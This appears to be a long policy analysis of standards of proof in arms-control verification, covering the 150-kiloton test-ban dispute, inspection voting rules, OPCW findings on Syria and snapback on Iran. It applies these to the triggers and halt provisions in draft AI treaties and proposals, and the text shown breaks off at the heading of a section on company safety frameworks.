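The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The limit was a political bargain. A Soviet negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that the delegation left the choice to the two leaders and expected 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

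Neither country had instruments at the other's test site, so each estimated yields from seismic waves. A seismologist measures the size of a particular wave on a distant recording and corrects it for distance and for conditions at the recording station, which gives the explosion's magnitude. A formula fitted to explosions of known size then converts magnitude into yield. It has roughly this form:

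magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

The constants depend on the rock. American analysts had calibrated the formula for Nevada, where hot and perhaps partly molten rock absorbs much of a blast's energy. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits waves strongly, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. Suppose b is 0.75 and the Kazakh rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude. An analyst using the Nevada formula will overestimate every yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a lawful test of 150 kilotons will look like one of 377 kilotons.

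Random error remains after a correction for the rock. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, describes this error with a "factor of uncertainty". A factor of 2 means that in 95% of cases the true yield lies between half the estimate and twice the estimate. The US government usually cited a factor of 2 for Soviet tests, while most seismologists thought newer methods could achieve about 1.5. Much of the improvement would come from combining independent methods. If n methods each have a factor of F, their combined factor is F^(1/√n), so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5. At the Nevada site, which American seismologists knew well, the factor was 1.3.

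### "Likely" violations

In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were "a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. The treaty set no standard of proof, so nothing in it showed whether a likely violation was enough to accuse the other side.

Many seismologists disagreed with the finding. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. Measurement error would produce this pattern even if both countries were complying, because if a country tests several bombs of exactly 150 kilotons, about half the estimates will come out higher. The seven largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1982 also pointed to compliance. By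 one calculation, their yields were nearly identical and close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if engineers had designed the bombs to fit the limit.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* takes the opposing view, accusing the Carter administration of introducing the correction for Kazakh rock in 1977 to avoid challenging the Soviet Union. Tests that American specialists had put at around 300 kilotons became lawful when the formula changed. Within a year, the think tank adds, Soviet tests again appeared to exceed the limit by about a factor of two.

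Some correction was necessary because the rock did differ. But the accusation was hard to refute while the size of the correction was uncertain and American officials chose it themselves. A government that wants to find more or fewer violations can argue for different values of a and b without changing the limit of 150.

The two governments agreed in 1974 that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations. This allowance covered bombs that exploded more strongly than their designers had predicted, but not mistakes in the other side's measurements.

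Calibration would have helped, but the treaty provided for it only after ratification, when the two sides would exchange geological data and the yields of a few past explosions. The US Senate held back partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, so the two sides never exchanged the data that might have reassured it. Many experts questioned the value of the exchange anyway, since the treaty gave neither side a way to check the other's figures.

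### One test against the limit

The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of Soviet nuclear tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole beside the bomb, and the expanding shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable. They then calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The drawback is that foreign staff and equipment must be at the site for every test.

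In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one nuclear explosion on its territory. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), these Joint Verification Experiments were a step towards the verification system needed before ratification. They also let seismologists test their formula for estimating yields in Kazakhstan. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used only seismic waves to estimate the Soviet explosion of 14 September at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site result. One explosion can't prove that every earlier estimate was right, but a formula that overstated or understated Soviet yields by a factor of two would have given a very different figure.

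Their estimate had a factor of uncertainty of 1.28 at the 68% level, giving a range of 88 to 145 kilotons. At the 95% level, the factor is about 1.6 and the range is about 70 to 183 kilotons, which includes the 150-kiloton limit. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the seismic waves are the only evidence, there is about a 13% chance that the explosion exceeded the limit. The test was therefore lawful on the balance of probabilities, but it would have counted as a breach under a rule-out standard that required 90% certainty of compliance.

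The same arithmetic shows how high a seismic estimate must be before a finding body can declare a breach of the 150-kiloton limit. The table again assumes no other evidence.

| Standard for finding a breach | Estimate needed, uncertainty factor 2 | Factor 1.5 | Factor 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out: breach unless 90% sure of compliance | 95 kt | 115 kt | 126 kt |
| Balance of probabilities | 150 kt | 150 kt | 150 kt |
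| Clear and convincing evidence, taken as 75% | 190 kt | 172 kt | 164 kt |
| Beyond reasonable doubt, taken as 90% | 236 kt | 196 kt | 178 kt |

A limit of 150 kilotons can therefore mean anything from 95 to 236 kilotons in practice, depending on a standard of proof that the treaty does not state. Better measurement narrows this range. Moving from the balance of probabilities to the criminal standard raises the required estimate by 86 kilotons when the measurement uncertainty is a factor of 2, but by only 28 kilotons when it is a factor of 1.3.

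Repeated tests complicate the choice because they make both false accusations and the detection of cheating more likely. If a country sets off 20 bombs of exactly 150 kilotons and its rival declares a breach whenever it is 95% sure, there is about a 64% chance of at least one false accusation. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that a cheating country can't predict which way the random error will go, so each test above the limit increases the chance that at least one will look like a clear violation.

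The governments responded to the dispute by improving the measurements. A new protocol, which took effect with the treaty in December 1990, let each side measure the other's tests on site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and inspect the test site if it was above 35. The protocol covered cables, holes and seismic stations in great detail but didn't set a standard of proof. It came too late to settle much, because the Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test that October.

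A capability trigger could also use a number. For example, the network clause might require a halt once a model takes control of eight of ten standard test networks. The parties could easily agree on the count, but the panel would still need to know how well success on those networks predicts success against live defenders. Without calibration, that prediction would be as open to dispute as the Nevada formula was in Kazakhstan. The nearest equivalent of the 1988 experiment would be to run the model against a few realistic networks with human defenders and compare the results.

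### Votes to stop or start an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member's territory. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, a three-quarters majority votes that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has its own Executive Council, an inspection takes place only if at least 30 of the Council's 51 members vote for it. Johnson, who campaigned for the test ban and reported on the talks from Geneva, recounts in *Unfinished Business* (2009) that negotiators called the first approach "red light" and the second "green light".

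If 20 members of a 51-member council want an inspection and 31 do not, supporters are ten votes short under the 30-vote rule. If the council instead needed a three-quarters majority to stop the inspection, opponents would need 39 votes, and the inspection would go ahead. The outcome changes even though the evidence and the members' opinions of it are the same. Like other decision rules, neither sets a standard of proof, and neither prevents members from voting to please an ally.

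There is a good argument for making inspections easy to start. A needless inspection annoys the host and may expose secrets, but refusing one may let a violation go undiscovered. Some evidence of a nuclear explosion, including aftershocks and radioactive xenon gas, also disappears quickly. The break-even formula would put the threshold for an inspection well below the one for punishing a violation.

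Governments divided over the test-ban rule largely according to how much they feared being inspected:

| Government or draft | Rule it favoured for the test ban treaty |
|---|---|
| United States | Quick decisions and early access; at first it refused to accept more than a simple majority to start an inspection |
| China | Two-thirds to start, after compulsory consultations |
| Israel | Two-thirds to start, after ten days of compulsory consultations |
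| India and Pakistan | Two-thirds or three-quarters to start, after compulsory consultations |
| Russia | Two-thirds to start, within seven days of the request |
| Iran's draft of February 1996 | The first phase goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
| Chair's draft of May 1996 | A simple majority to start |

Israel worried that hostile neighbours would demand inspections of its nuclear facility at Dimona. China feared that the United States and its allies would outvote it on the Council. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that starting an inspection was a matter of substance, which required a two-thirds majority under the draft's general rules, and warned that China could not sign a treaty that let a simple majority start one. In direct talks with the Americans, he accepted three-fifths, which Britain, France and Russia had already said they could accept. The United States agreed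 because it did not want to lose China's signature. The three-fifths rule was the only substantive change to the chair's last draft.

Negotiators fought just as hard over which evidence could support a request. The United States wanted to use all its intelligence, while China and Pakistan, which said they had been victims of false American intelligence, would accept only data from the treaty's own monitoring network. France proposed weighting the two kinds of evidence differently. Australia's draft went further and set one voting rule for requests based on network data and another for requests based only on national intelligence. This would have been close to graded standards of proof, except that the voting rule would have varied instead of the required degree of certainty.

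The final text lets governments use national intelligence if it is consistent with international law, which negotiators understood to exclude espionage. China also failed to get compulsory consultations. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, the treaty only encourages members to consult before requesting an inspection, although a state must explain a suspicious event within 48 hours if another member or the Council asks. The treaty therefore specifies which evidence Council members may consider and how quickly they must act, but not how strong the evidence must be.

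The United States had been less consistent on chemical weapons. In 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft allowing inspections "anytime, anywhere", and some observers think the United States never expected the Soviet Union to agree. When Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the idea, American intelligence agencies, defence officials and chemical companies began to worry about inspections at home. In 1991 the United States proposed a much slower procedure. Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands objected, while China, India, Iran and Pakistan cautiously approved. Revelations about how Iraq had evaded nuclear inspectors then strengthened the case for intrusive inspections, and an Australian compromise with British proposals for protecting sensitive sites restored much of the original idea.

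No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so the Council has never voted on stopping one. The test-ban rule is also unused, because the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that 168 states supported a UN resolution calling for its entry into force and only the United States opposed it. The red-light rule may have deterred some cheating, but the lack of known requests suggests that governments can be reluctant to accuse each other even when the voting rule strongly favours the accuser.

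### "Reasonable grounds" in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, investigated Syria without a challenge inspection. Its fact-finding mission could determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In June 2018 the member states voted to have OPCW staff identify the perpetrators. Russia and its allies opposed the new task, and that November members voted 99 to 27 for a budget that included it, as Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* describes.

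The June 2018 decision did not specify how sure the staff had to be before naming anyone. They chose "reasonable grounds", the standard that UN commissions of inquiry generally use. The first report of the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (OPCW, 2020) defines this as enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that someone was involved. The team compared it with the standard for an arrest warrant in Article 58 of the Rome Statute. It considered a modest standard appropriate because it could not convict anybody or make a final finding that Syria had broken the Convention. Those matters were for courts and the OPCW's member states to decide later.

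The team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017, and that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on its hospital on 25 March. It was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

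The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* records that Syria rejected the report "in form and content". The Russian Federation's *On the OPCW Investigations into Incidents* (2020) attacked the standard itself, presenting the words "reasonable grounds to believe" as proof that the investigators "were unable to reach an unequivocal conclusion". Russia also objected that the team had never visited Ltamenah and had relied on anonymous witnesses. It argued that nobody could be sure where the samples came from, because the White Helmets, a rescue organization in opposition areas, had handed them over in another country months after the attacks.

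Some of these were fair questions about the evidence, but the first objection was mistaken about the standard, which is the minimum required and not a measure of the strength of the case. A body that requires reasonable grounds may have far stronger evidence. The team wrote that its conclusions were "the only ones that could reasonably be reached" from the information as a whole. In the Bashir appeal, the International Criminal Court's judges had equated that test with proof beyond reasonable doubt. The report would have been harder to dismiss if the team had stated its actual confidence next to the standard. An AI panel could state both, for example by reporting that it needed 50% confidence and had 85%.

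The complaint about the missing visit is even weaker, because the team had asked for access several times and Syria had not granted it. *Corfu Channel* allows freer inferences for this kind of gap.

Findings made on this modest standard still had a serious consequence. In April 2021, after a second report blamed Syria for another attack, the member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights in the OPCW. The decision required only a two-thirds majority, and the member states had no written standard for deciding whether a finding on reasonable grounds justified the suspension.

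After President Assad fled Syria in December 2024, the new authorities let investigators enter freely and gave them documents. The OPCW (2026) then found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder near Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people. The team still used the standard it had chosen in 2019, but Russia's complaint about remote investigation no longer applied.

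### Sanctions on Iran by notification

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which included a mechanism, known as "snapback", for reversing the relief. Any state in the deal could notify the Council that it believed another was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments. If the Council did not vote within 30 days to continue the relief, the old sanctions would return automatically.

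Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions on Iran, but under this procedure any permanent member could veto the resolution needed to keep the old ones from returning. Just Security, an American law journal, reports that the negotiators wanted a process that nobody could stop. The resolution that set up the procedure did not define "significant", set a standard of proof for the notice, or require a neutral body to check it.

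The first attempt to restore the sanctions, by a notice the United States sent in August 2020, failed because the United States had left the deal in 2018. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the move, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The dispute was about whether the United States still counted as a participant, not about what Iran had done.

Those three European states, known as the E3, sent their own notice on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites and seven weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025) delivered the letter, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général*, for their foreign ministers. It contained a good deal of evidence, citing reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that Iran had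 8,413 kilograms of enriched uranium in gas form, 28 times the limit. About 409 kilograms were enriched to 60%, while the deal allowed at most 3.67%. That amount was more than nine times the quantity from which, by the IAEA's definition, the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded".

A written standard of proof would probably have changed little. Iran had announced in 2019 that it would stop keeping some of its commitments, and defended this as a response to the American withdrawal. Iran and the E3 mainly disagreed about whether the E3 had the right to send the notice. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) sets out the arguments of Iran, Russia and China on that question.

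They first accused the E3 of bad faith. Iran had signed an agreement on inspections with the IAEA on 9 September, and its foreign minister said that he had also reached an understanding with his French counterpart before American pressure undid it. They also argued that the E3 had skipped the deal's dispute procedure. A complaint was supposed to go to a Joint Commission of the participants, then to foreign ministers and, if necessary, to an advisory board, before anyone notified the Security Council. Finally, they argued that states which had broken the deal could not enforce it, and that the E3 had broken it by complying with American sanctions and imposing new ones of their own. Iran accused the three of "chronic non-compliance" in a letter to the IAEA.

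The E3 replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020, that the participants had agreed to extend its deadlines, and that the Joint Commission had met about it that February. Iran had twice rejected compromises in 2022. In a letter in early August, the E3 (2025) had already called themselves "clearly and unambiguously legally justified" in using snapback.

The text of the resolution favours the E3, because its paragraph on snapback requires only a notice. The best argument against them is that the deal is annexed to the resolution, so the two belong together, and that the E3 once criticized Iran for not exhausting the dispute procedure. The two sides disagree about whether that procedure took place. Sedehi writes that the Joint Commission never convened for it, while the E3 give a date for the meeting in their letter. The advisory board could have examined the question,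 but nobody used the board, and its opinion would not have been binding. The argument that wrongdoers lose their rights is weaker, since the International Court of Justice has treated it with great caution.

In September 2025 the Council failed to adopt a South Korean draft that would have continued the relief, and then a Russian and Chinese draft that would have extended the deadline. Security Council Report (2025), a group that follows the Council's work, noted that Western members disliked the extension because it asked for no concessions from Iran. Russia took part in the voting while insisting that the notice was void.

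According to the E3, the sanctions returned on 28 September. China, Iran and Russia called the notice "legally and procedurally flawed" in a joint letter published by the Iranian news agency IRNA (2025). They maintain that all UN sanctions ended when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October. No court or agency has the authority to settle the dispute for both sides.

The mechanism prevented permanent members from vetoing the return of sanctions, but they can still obstruct enforcement. The committee that supervises the sanctions works by consensus, so Russia or China can block its decisions and even its agenda. In September 2026, a day after the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the two countries opposed a push to revive the committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later they vetoed an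 American proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions, although 11 members voted for it (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). UN members can still cite the sanctions when they restrict trade with Iran, but Sedehi expects many to hold back because the sanctions' legal status is in doubt.

A notification rule would be more dangerous in the network clause, where the facts would be in dispute. A government could sincerely believe that a rival's model could take over company networks when the panel put the chance at 20%, or it could pretend to believe this to stop a competitor's training. Either way, its notification would start the halt, and if it also had a veto over resuming, the rival could not end the halt by proving the model harmless.

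## Draft AI treaties: triggers with little said about proof

Researchers and campaigners have published several drafts of a treaty to limit AI development, though no government has adopted one. Most use a numerical threshold, as the limit on nuclear tests did. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group. It is meant to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until somebody can build it safely.

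Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations.

Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent and argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words. But that limit led to years of dispute over measurement. Computing operations should be easier to measure than explosive yield, but only in data centres that a state has declared.

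### Why the drafters count operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) group would have preferred a capability trigger, but its example agreement uses compute thresholds. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody can know what a model can do until it is trained, and that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. A developer can estimate a training run's operations in advance, so a compute limit can stop the run before it starts.

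The disadvantage of a numerical limit is that it goes out of date. By one estimate the group uses, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If the agreement took two years to negotiate, a run of 10^24 operations would by then produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 today. The negotiators would have to lower the limit to about 10^23 to hold capabilities at the level first intended. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms and lets officials adjust the limits.

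Drafters also disagree about where regulation should start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of 10,000. Two of these proposals don't rely on computation alone. The campaign group PauseAI would also cover models whose capabilities "are expected to exceed GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model, although it concedes that capabilities are hard to predict. Cass-Beggs and others would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate safety mechanisms exist.

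MIRI's objection to capability triggers applies only partly to the network clause, which would halt the training of stronger models if an existing model could take over a company network. The halt would come too late to prevent that first model, which thieves might copy, but it could still prevent a stronger one.

### "Worrisome" capabilities

The MIRI agreement includes a capability test, mainly for the monitored runs between the two limits. If monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agreement's expert agency, the Coalition Technical Body, can pause that run or a whole class of runs until it "deems it safe" to continue.

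This provision does not list the capabilities that count as worrisome, and it sets no standard of proof. The word "indicates" suggests a low one, perhaps no higher than reasonable grounds. The agency "can" order a pause but does not have to, even if it is certain that a model is dangerous, so the provision is strictly a power and not a trigger clause.

The wording also seems to make a pause harder to end than to start. Suppose officials consider a model worrisome if there is a 20% chance that it can take over company networks, and safe only if the chance is below 5%. At 10%, they would not pause a run, but they would not let a paused one resume either. They might have good reasons for extra caution after an alarm, but the agreement gives neither number, so a developer with a paused run could not tell how much evidence of safety to collect.

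Scher and colleagues present their text as an illustration and leave many details to annexes. They point out that states settled the details of nuclear inspections in separate agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Leaving details for later suits inspection routines better than a standard of proof, because governments might then negotiate the standard knowing whose models were closest to a pause.

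Vetoes could matter more than this wording. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, and each could veto any decision of the technical body. If the body put the chance at 65% and paused an American run, the American government could cancel the pause without disputing the evidence. Blocking a run before it starts would be much easier than pausing it later, because inspectors from both countries must approve each monitored run in writing, and either can refuse without showing that the run is dangerous.

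*Article IV*, a version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same sentence about worrisome capabilities but different procedures. If the agency does not respond to a proposed run within 30 days, the developer can go ahead. The agency can extend this period repeatedly, although a state may appeal against excessive delay. In the paper, the agency's silence counts as a refusal, so the difference works much like a change in the burden of proof.

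The two versions also differ on how exemptions are approved, for example for medical technology. The website version requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, while the paper lets the technical body grant them unless a Council member vetoes the decision. If the agency finds that a declared run broke the treaty, the website version requires it to give every party enough information to check the finding. The paper guarantees information about declared runs only to the United States and China.

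### Who has to convince whom

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. National AI safety institutes would test models above a compute threshold during development. The institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", which seems to put the burden of proof on the developer. But the next sentence requires states to pause development if the institutes "determine that a model poses unacceptable risk", which seems to shift the burden to whoever wants the pause.

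Suppose an institute thinks there is a 30% chance that a model's risk is unacceptable. The developer has failed the first test, because the institute is not convinced that the risk is acceptable. But the institute could hardly determine that the risk is unacceptable, so the second test doesn't require anyone to stop the developer. At 65%, the result would depend on how sure an institute must be before it "determines" that a risk is unacceptable, which the proposal doesn't specify. It also doesn't specify what would end a pause.

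The institutes could ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument that "proves" risks are below set levels. Scholefield and colleagues give the example of the American nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the chance of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. An institute that set such a limit would still need a standard of proof to settle how sure it must be that the true risk is below the limit.

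An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so other countries would have to accept its results. The American institute would then choose how much proof to require before pausing American models, and the Chinese authorities would do the same for Chinese models. The proposal has no procedure for resolving disagreements between them.

The wider literature is divided on the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who assumes that governments will have to prove a model dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti therefore recommends tests that would persuade sceptics, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would ideally have developers show how a system reaches its conclusions,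 but they concede that developers can't yet do this.

Righetti also observes that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A developer with a weak model could therefore easily meet a burden of showing safety. A developer whose model passes would find this harder. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that current tests can't certify a system as safe. If developers had the burden and the standard was high, perhaps no model that passed could meet it, and a treaty meant to be conditional would become a ban.

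Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, puts a narrower burden on developers. Those using between 10^21 and 10^24 operations "must show" that they are following appropriate safeguards. This is evidence of the developer's conduct rather than the model's capabilities, so a developer could carry out every audit and risk assessment and still produce a model that takes over company networks.

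Miotti's treaty bans systems above 10^24 operations. It also bans human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous" AI, however little computation they need. The treaty sets no standard of proof for these capability triggers and names no body to decide whether they have been met. The parties promise only to negotiate an agency later. The treaty defines human-level AI as matching human performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and two rival governments could sincerely disagree about whether a model one of them already has fits that definition. They would have to settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful method that both accepted.

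### "Credible evidence" and the use of force

Scher and colleagues do specify what evidence is needed to act on suspected cheating. "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities is enough for a challenge inspection. "Credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to, is enough for "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

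The agreement does not define either phrase. "Credible" normally describes whether a source deserves belief, not how probable the conclusion is. A believable defector's report might count as credible evidence of a secret data centre even if contrary satellite images left the probability that the centre exists at 20%.

So the evidence needed to bomb a building may be no stronger than the evidence needed to inspect it, whereas the Rome Statute requires stronger proof as the consequences become more serious. The agreement restricts force in other ways. Force must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies states must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

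A low threshold makes sense if superintelligence would kill everyone, as the agreement's preamble warns. If failing to stop it is 1,000 times as harmful as a mistaken strike, the break-even formula gives a threshold of about 0.1%. But a mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state could also do enormous harm by starting a catastrophic war.

Another provision reduces what an attacker has to prove. If someone develops AI above the compute limits without authorization, the parties must assume that the aim is superintelligence. A state considering a strike would need credible evidence of the unauthorized development but not of its purpose. In the Myanmar case, the judges largely agreed about what the army had done but split nine to six over why. This assumption would prevent a similar split. The agreement doesn't specify whether the accused state can rebut the assumption, for example by showing that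 the model only forecasts the weather.

The attacking state judges the evidence itself. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards and can rule on other alleged breaches, but the agreement sets no standard of proof for either task. The Council decides by consensus, and the articles on disputes and protective actions do not require an accused member to abstain. As long as the United States and China were members, each could block a ruling against itself. Each could also block an inspection of its own sites, since inspections need consensus too. Inspections are therefore harder to start than under the nuclear test-ban treaty, where 30 of 51 votes are enough.

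### What would end a halt

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions altogether, such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, but they leave the details open. Miotti would let the future agency lift the moratorium once it has "compelling evidence" that it can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. "Compelling" sounds like a demanding standard of proof, but the treaty doesn't define it, and the agency would be judging its own competence.

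None of the arms-control and environmental treaties surveyed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) sets out conditions that would end the whole treaty once its purpose had been achieved. An ideal condition for relaxing an AI limit would be accurate, tracking the real level of risk even when companies try to satisfy it artificially, and verifiable, so that everybody could tell when the parties had met it.

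Accuracy and verifiability conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but the risk may be no lower when it arrives, and developers who expect the limit to expire could spend the time preparing for a burst of training. Expert consensus could track the risk more closely, but governments might not agree that a consensus existed. Finke ranks accuracy first, then national sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking depends on governments fearing AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they feared it less, verifiability would matter more.

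The same conflict arises in deciding when a halt should start, since compute limits are easier to verify but capability tests are closer to the danger. A written standard of proof could help a little, because the parties would have agreed how much doubt could remain when the experts made their decision, though it would not make a model's abilities easier to measure.

Finke considers asking an expert council to estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years. As worded, the example would end the agreement if that chance were "substantially lower" with the agreement than without it, which is when the agreement would be most useful. Finke presumably means the opposite, but governments would still disagree about what "substantially" means. If the council estimated a 4% chance with the agreement and 6% without it, some governments would call two percentage points a small difference,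 and others would reply that ending the agreement would raise the risk by half.

The council could instead judge solutions to specific problems listed in advance, much as mathematicians have offered prizes for famous problems. One candidate is progress on AI systems with provable safety guarantees. Governments could check a proof more easily than a forecast, but a system that meets the proven requirement might still be dangerous in ways the requirement doesn't cover.

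Finke recommends a fixed period of restrictions, after which a new organization, set up at the start, would specify the conditions for safe development. This would give experts time to learn which evidence is informative, but states would have to sign before knowing what proof would release them from the restrictions.

Finke would let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances and suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. The state decides for itself whether "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, without having to convince anyone else.

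### Two proposals for American law

The most specific evidence test for a halt comes from a proposal for US domestic law. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let senior officials order an emergency halt to the development or use of a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court should require "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm" to uphold the order. ARI complains that the Trump administration already uses "unspecified criteria" to prevent releases of advanced models.

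American courts often treat "substantial evidence" as a lower standard than the balance of probabilities, so a 65% chance that a model could take over company networks might well be enough to establish that ability. "Imminent severe harm" is harder to establish. If the model were unused on a secure server, a judge could accept that it had the ability and still refuse to extend the halt. The blueprint leaves the criteria for the first 72 hours to the eventual statute.

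ARI also wants a rule with the opposite default. If anyone disputed whether a developer's safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would have to stop until the dispute was resolved, and nobody would first have to show imminent harm. Officials who lacked the evidence for an emergency order might be tempted to challenge a safeguard instead, unless the law limited who could raise a dispute and on what grounds.

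Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines American legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will start with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could grow over time.

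A waiting period needs no finding that the model is dangerous, and it ends on a known date. It gives testers time to look for problems, but if on day 90 they estimate a 65% chance that the model is dangerous, they would still need a separate rule for deciding whether to let the developer proceed.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would give the government power to prevent or discourage the release of any model that carries "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". That phrase describes the size of the risk, not how sure officials must be that it exists. The power also applies to deployment, not training.

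### The proposals compared

Words in quotation marks come from the proposals, while "implies" marks an interpretation of their wording.

| Proposal | What starts the halt or wait | Who decides | How sure they must be | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, compute limit | Training above 10^24 operations | States enforce the ban; the Executive Council rules on breaches | Silent | A higher limit or an exemption |
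| Scher and colleagues, monitored runs | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviours | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Silent; "indicates" implies a low standard | The body "deems it safe", which implies a burden on those who want to resume |
| *Article IV*, monitored runs | The same | The treaty's agency | The same | The same |
| Scholefield and colleagues | "Unacceptable risk" | National safety institutes | No level stated; "convinced" implies a burden on the developer, "determine" the reverse | Silent |
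| Miotti | Systems above 10^24 operations, or human-level or "highly dangerous" AI | States, until they create an agency | Silent | "Compelling evidence" that the agency can build advanced AI safely |
| ARI, emergency order (US law only) | A threat of severe harm | Senior officials, then a court | First 72 hours: left to the statute; court: "substantial evidence" | Expiry or a court ruling |
| Amodei, speed limit (US law only) | Plans to use a new frontier model to improve the next | No finding of danger needed | Not applicable | The end of the waiting period |

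## AI companies' safety frameworks: acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

AI companies already use capability triggers, so these triggers have a track record that those in the draft treaties lack. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are published frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has one of them. Each company decides for itself whether a model it trained has reached a threshold.

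### Safeguards without a finding

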